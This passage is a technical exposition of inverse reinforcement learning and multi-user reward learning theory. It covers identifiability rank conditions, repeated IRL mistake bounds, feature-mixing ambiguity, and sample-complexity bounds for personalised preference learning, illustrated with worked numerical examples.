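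*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a condition that a computer can check to tell whether two agents differ enough to identify their shared reward. With |S| states, the observer must find a value function for each agent, giving 2|S| unknowns. Each state-action pair gives one linear equation. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix of these equations has rank 2|S| − 1. A 10 by 10 grid with four actions gives 400 equations for 200 unknowns. Two agents whose moves were random 20% and 40% of the time met the condition.

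The rank condition determines what an observer could learn from perfect data. With real data, environments that barely differ help little. If the two people in the coffee example had discount factors of 0.9 and 0.88, an error of less than half a percentage point in how often one of them turns right would change the estimate of w by about 1, as much as its true value.

For multi-task learning, the most restrictive condition is that both agents have the same reward. If the second agent likes the sofa less, the two equations still have a solution, but it is wrong. Larger problems usually have more equations than unknowns, so a disagreement between the agents may leave the system with no solution. These theorems therefore don't justify using one user's demonstrations to resolve ambiguity about another user's reward. The robot has to see the same user in different enough environments, or know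 more about the form of the reward.

### Ambiguity that no number of experts removes

Rolland and colleagues also prove that some ambiguity remains, however many experts are observed, when part of the state changes independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state. A person may prefer quiet mornings to noisy ones, but if they can't affect the traffic outside, this preference never influences how they carry a mug. An observer can add any reward that depends only on the traffic without changing the predicted behaviour. The ambiguity matters when a robot can do something the person couldn't, such as closing a window.

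A reward can transfer to a new environment without being fully identified. According to Rolland and colleagues, this works when watching an expert in the new environment would not narrow down the reward any further. Every reward that fits the old demonstrations then gives the best behaviour in the new environment. If the condition fails, at least one reward that fits them gives worse behaviour. They tested this on a grid where wind pushed the agent around. The reward was not identifiable, and adding experts beyond the first four, each with a different pattern of wind, did not narrow it down further. An agent trained on a reward fitted to those four experts behaved optimally under a new pattern.

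Knowing the reward's features can remove the ambiguity completely. In a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies at random, the equations had rank 552, below the 799 needed to identify the reward. Rolland and colleagues then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, the capital left after depreciation, and new investment. This made the reward fully identifiable, because no weighted sum of these features depends on productivity alone.

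A learned representation could help in the same way, by ruling out rewards that its features cannot express. But the theorem assumes the features are given and correct.

### Repeated IRL: one person, many tasks

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017), the tasks share a reward instead of features. A person has a private reward θ that is the same in every task, and each task adds its own known reward R. For a self-driving car, R might reward parking in a space, while θ covers courtesy, such as not boxing in the neighbouring cars.

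If the robot can design the tasks, it can find θ by binary search. In every state of the environment, one action keeps the person in place and the other moves them to a reference state worth zero. The robot chooses R, and the person stays only if θ(s) + R(s) is at least zero. Each demonstration halves the range of possible values for every state at once, so ten demonstrations shrink an initial range of −1 to 1 to a width of about 0.002.

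Cao and colleagues need only two environments because how often their agents choose each action shows how strong their preferences are. For example, an agent might turn right 73% of the time in one room and 31% in another. Amin and colleagues' demonstrator always takes the best action, so each demonstration shows which option is better but not by how much. Two environments are enough for human demonstrators only if people choose actions with the frequencies that Cao and colleagues' formula predicts.

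A household robot usually can't choose its tasks. For that case, Amin and colleagues count mistakes, meaning tasks in which the robot's behaviour falls short of the best by more than a tolerance ε. The robot keeps an ellipsoid of candidate rewards and acts on the one at its centre. After a mistake, the person demonstrates the right behaviour, which rules out the half of the ellipsoid on the wrong side of the centre. The robot then encloses what is left in a new, smaller ellipsoid. With d unknown reward values between −1 and 1, the number of mistakes is at most

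2d(d + 1) ln(4√d / ε),

however many tasks the robot faces. For d = 4 and ε = 0.1, this is about 175. No algorithm can guarantee fewer than on the order of d log(1/ε). If the person shows single trajectories instead of the full behaviour, the upper bound grows by a factor of roughly 1/ε².

The robot can stop making mistakes without ever identifying θ. In a kitchen that never changes, it can keep copying one demonstration while the reward stays ambiguous. If the kitchen later changes, the robot may make another mistake and learn more about the reward from the correction.

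Even a robot that can set R freely may learn nothing about part of θ if the environment is fixed. For example, if every route through a room passes the laptop at the same distance, no demonstration can show how much the person cares about that distance. Amin and colleagues measure the variety of the available behaviours by a singular value of the matrix that describes them, and the guaranteed accuracy worsens proportionally as this value falls.

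### Mixing the features

In the multi-task methods, the system has to learn the features as well. User u has the reward w_u · φ, and nothing in the data says what the individual features in φ are. For any invertible matrix A,

w · φ = (A⁻ᵀw) · (Aφ).

A system could therefore replace the features φ with the mixtures Aφ, adjust everyone's weights to match, and predict exactly the same choices.

In the language-model example, a user with weights of (1.5, −0.5) had a reward gap of 1.1 between two responses whose features differed by (0.5, −0.7). If we replace the two features with their sum and their difference, the responses differ by (−0.2, 1.2), the user's weights become (0.5, 1), and the gap is still −0.1 + 1.2 = 1.1. We can fit a new user's weights equally well with either pair of features.

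Mixing can still affect predictions when answers are scarce, because most methods then limit the size of the weights. This user's weights have a squared length of 2.5 on the original features and 1.25 on the mixed ones, so a penalty on large weights would constrain them more on the original features. Only rotations and reflections leave such a penalty unchanged. The effect of LoRe's requirement that weights be non-negative and sum to 1 also depends on how training mixed the features.

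### Which users reveal a feature

Suppose a reward has two features, distance from the laptop and tilt of the mug, and the training users have weights (1, 0), (2, 0) and (0.5, 0). None of them cares about tilt. A system can predict all three users perfectly from the laptop feature alone, and a thousand more users of this kind would provide no information about tilt. If the system learns only the laptop feature, it cannot represent a new user with weights (0, 1).

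The training users have to differ in how they trade the two features off, not just care about both. If their weights are (1, 1) and (2, 2), their choices reveal only the sum of the features, a sort of general carefulness. A representation learned from those choices again cannot express the preferences of a new user who wants a level mug but likes it close to the laptop.

Users with weights (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) reveal both features, but the second, tilt, only weakly. To isolate tilt, the system has to subtract the first user's reward from the second's and multiply by ten, which also multiplies any error in the difference by ten. Statistical error shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so making up for this takes about 100 times as many answers.

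Singular values measure the same thing for any number of users and features. If W is the matrix whose columns are the training users' weights, its smallest singular value measures how strongly the users reveal the feature combination they reveal least. For users with weights (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), the singular values are about 1.42 and 0.07. For (1, 0) and (0, 1), both are 1.

*Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2020) requires the square of the smallest singular value of the task-weight matrix to be at least of order T/k, for T training tasks and k features. With weights of length about 1, this means the tasks cover all directions about evenly. For two users and two features, T/k is 1. A smallest singular value of 0.07 has a square of about 0.005, which is about 200 times too small. Some pairs of users can agree, as long as the group as a whole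 covers every direction.

In real groups, people's weights may vary little. Eldagla and colleagues could remove all individual deviations from the common weights with almost no loss of accuracy. If people's true weights are that similar, W is close to rank one, and training on more of these people would add little.

### How much data the shared features save

Du and colleagues' main theorem is about regression, in which every example comes with a noisy numerical score. An input consists of d numbers, and the score depends on k linear combinations of them. The learner fits these combinations and the weights of all T training tasks together, using n examples per task. It then freezes the combinations and fits k weights to m examples of a new task. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the expected error beyond the unavoidable noise, in units of the noise variance, is of order

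dk/(nT) + k/m.

The shared representation has dk unknowns, and all nT training examples help to estimate them. The new task adds k unknowns, which only its own m examples help to estimate. Learning the new task from scratch gives an error of order d/m.

Take d = 1,000 inputs, k = 5 features, T = 1,000 tasks with n = 50 examples each, and m = 50 examples of the new task. Both terms are then 0.1, against 20 for learning from scratch. (An error of 20 times the noise variance just means that 50 examples can't determine 1,000 weights.)

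However, the theorem doesn't cover this example, because it requires n to be well above d. Ten tasks with 5,000 examples each give the same two terms and come much closer to its conditions. But with that much data, a learner could already do fairly well on each training task separately, with an error of order 0.2. The guarantee therefore applies to a few tasks with plenty of data, while reward learning typically has many users with a few answers each. The formula may also hold in that setting, but this theorem doesn't prove it.

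The formula also gives an average over new tasks whose weights favour no particular direction. For one specific new task, however unusual its mix of the known features, Du and colleagues' bound is k²d/(nT) + k²/n + k/m. In the ten-task example, this is about 0.6 instead of 0.2. So the theory covers people with rare combinations of familiar concerns, but with a weaker guarantee.

Training inputs must also vary in every direction that the new task's inputs do. Training kitchens that all have the laptop on the left are not enough if the laptop's position varies in the new task.

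Many descriptions of meta-learning assume only that training and new tasks come from the same distribution. Du and colleagues point out that this assumption is not enough to benefit fully from large amounts of data per task. They cite an earlier example in which the error stays of order 1/T, where T is the number of training tasks, no matter how many examples each task has. Rare preferences cause a similar problem. If one user in 1,000 cares about tilt, a pool of 100 users has about a 90% chance of including no such user, and asking the same users more questions doesn't help.

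### Bounds for human comparisons

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, prove a similar result for comparisons. Each of M parties, which can be individuals or groups, supplies n answers under the Bradley–Terry model. The system knows which party gave each answer. It also has d features for every response, for example from a pretrained language model, and assumes that everyone's weights lie in a common r-dimensional subspace. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared error in each party's reward is at most of order

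(r² + (d r² ln d)/M + ln(M/δ)) / n.

Fitting each party separately gives an error of order d/n. With d = 1,000, r = 5, M = 1,000, n = 5,000 and δ = 0.05, sharing lowers the bound from 0.2 to about 0.04. With only ten parties, the shared bound is above 3, which is worse than separate fitting. The shared bound falls below 0.2 at about 180 parties, but that number is very rough because the bounds omit constants.

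The bound is probably too pessimistic for small groups. In a simulation with 24 parties, 24 features and a three-dimensional subspace, the joint method led to better collective decisions than separate fitting at every sample size, from 150 to 3,000 answers per party. The formula would predict no gain from sharing in this setting.

Zhong and colleagues also show that a system loses information if it discards the labels identifying who gave each answer. Suppose half the population gives options A, B and C rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half gives them 0, 0.5 and 1. Every comparison in the pooled answers then splits 50–50, as it would if nobody had a preference, so no amount of pooled data can identify B as the compromise. With the labels, the system can learn both sets of rewards and determine that B gives each half 0.5.

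Their aim is to choose one policy for all the parties, so they give no guarantee for an unseen user. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, do. Their algorithm learns k features from N training users, freezes them, and fits a new user's weights to that person's comparisons. It then chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable reward that still fits the data. If the features are linear and everybody answers p comparisons, the new user's loss compared with the best policy is at most of order

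√((dk²/N + k²) / p),

again without constants and logarithms. As the number of training users grows, dk²/N shrinks to nothing but k²/p remains. Other people can teach the system the features but not the new user's weights. Park and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order √(k/p) for personalisation, so even ideal features would not make the user's own answers unnecessary.

In the linear case, the theorem requires p to be of order d. LoRe's embeddings have 4,096 dimensions, but its new users on PRISM supplied only about four comparisons each for adaptation, so the theorem gives no guarantee for them. The theorem also requires the comparisons to cover the kinds of response that the best policy would give.

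The missing constants can also be enormous. As with VPL, consistent answers reveal little about the size of a reward gap, so Park and colleagues' bound includes a factor that grows with the range of rewards. Inside the bound's square root, this factor multiplies the term for fitting the new user's weights by up to about 90 if rewards lie between −1 and 1, and by up to about 160,000 if they lie between −3 and 3. A real system may do far better than these worst cases, but nobody could use the bound to decide how many questions to ask.

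Park and colleagues also analyse clustering. Adding clusters reduces the error from grouping people who disagree but increases the error from estimating more rewards with the same data.

More recent theory has loosened some of these conditions. The current version of Zhong and colleagues' paper describes a 2026 extension by Lee and colleagues that replaces fixed parties with users whose preferences depend on context and also studies shifts between training and test data. All the guarantees above assume honest answers, but a 2025 analysis by Kleine Buening and colleagues, also cited in the paper, found that people can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences to systems that combine many users' rewards.

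### Neural networks

Park and colleagues state their theorem for general features, not just linear ones, but they assume that any two representations with nearly the same predictions differ only by a rotation or reflection. They prove that this assumption holds for suitably normalised linear features. An ordinary neural network breaks the assumption, because doubling all its features and halving every user's weights leaves the predictions unchanged. Normalising the features would remove this problem, but a proof for deep networks would still have to rule out differences other than rotations and reflections.

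The bounds also assume that training finds the best possible fit. Du and colleagues' result for networks with one hidden layer needs no limit on the number of features but makes the same assumption. Its error falls with the square root of the amount of data, so halving the error takes four times as many examples instead of twice as many. The training guarantee Du and colleagues cite may require an exponentially wide network.

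Freezing a pretrained network and learning only linear combinations of its outputs, as LoRe does, avoids these difficulties, but the frozen outputs must already represent everything users care about. None of these theorems covers the inference networks of PEMIRL and VPL, or MAML when it adapts a whole network.

### Inconsistent people and unfamiliar concerns

All the reward-based results assume that a person's choices follow from a reward plus a particular kind of randomness. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that people don't follow this model. They prove their theorems for a wider class of random behaviour, but leave open whether any model in that class describes people better.

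Comparisons can also form a cycle. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each with 80% probability. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair, however many answers the person gives. Zhong and colleagues handle such cases by estimating the preference for each pair directly instead of fitting a reward. They then look for a random choice among the options that no alternative beats on average, which here means picking each option a third of the time. This works only for a finite list of situations and options, and because it learns no features, it needs separate data for each one.

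A user from outside the training population may have a reward that the shared features cannot express. Suppose the training users' data revealed only the laptop-distance feature, and a new user has weights (1, 1) on laptop distance and tilt. For two options whose features differ by (0.5, −0.7), this user picks the first 45% of the time. A model that gives laptop distance the correct weight but omits tilt predicts 62%.

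Such a model's features don't explain why the user only sometimes avoids the laptop, so the user's choices look inconsistent. Repeating a few questions could help distinguish the two cases. Someone who answers carelessly will often change their answers, whereas someone with a strong preference about tilt will mostly give the same ones.
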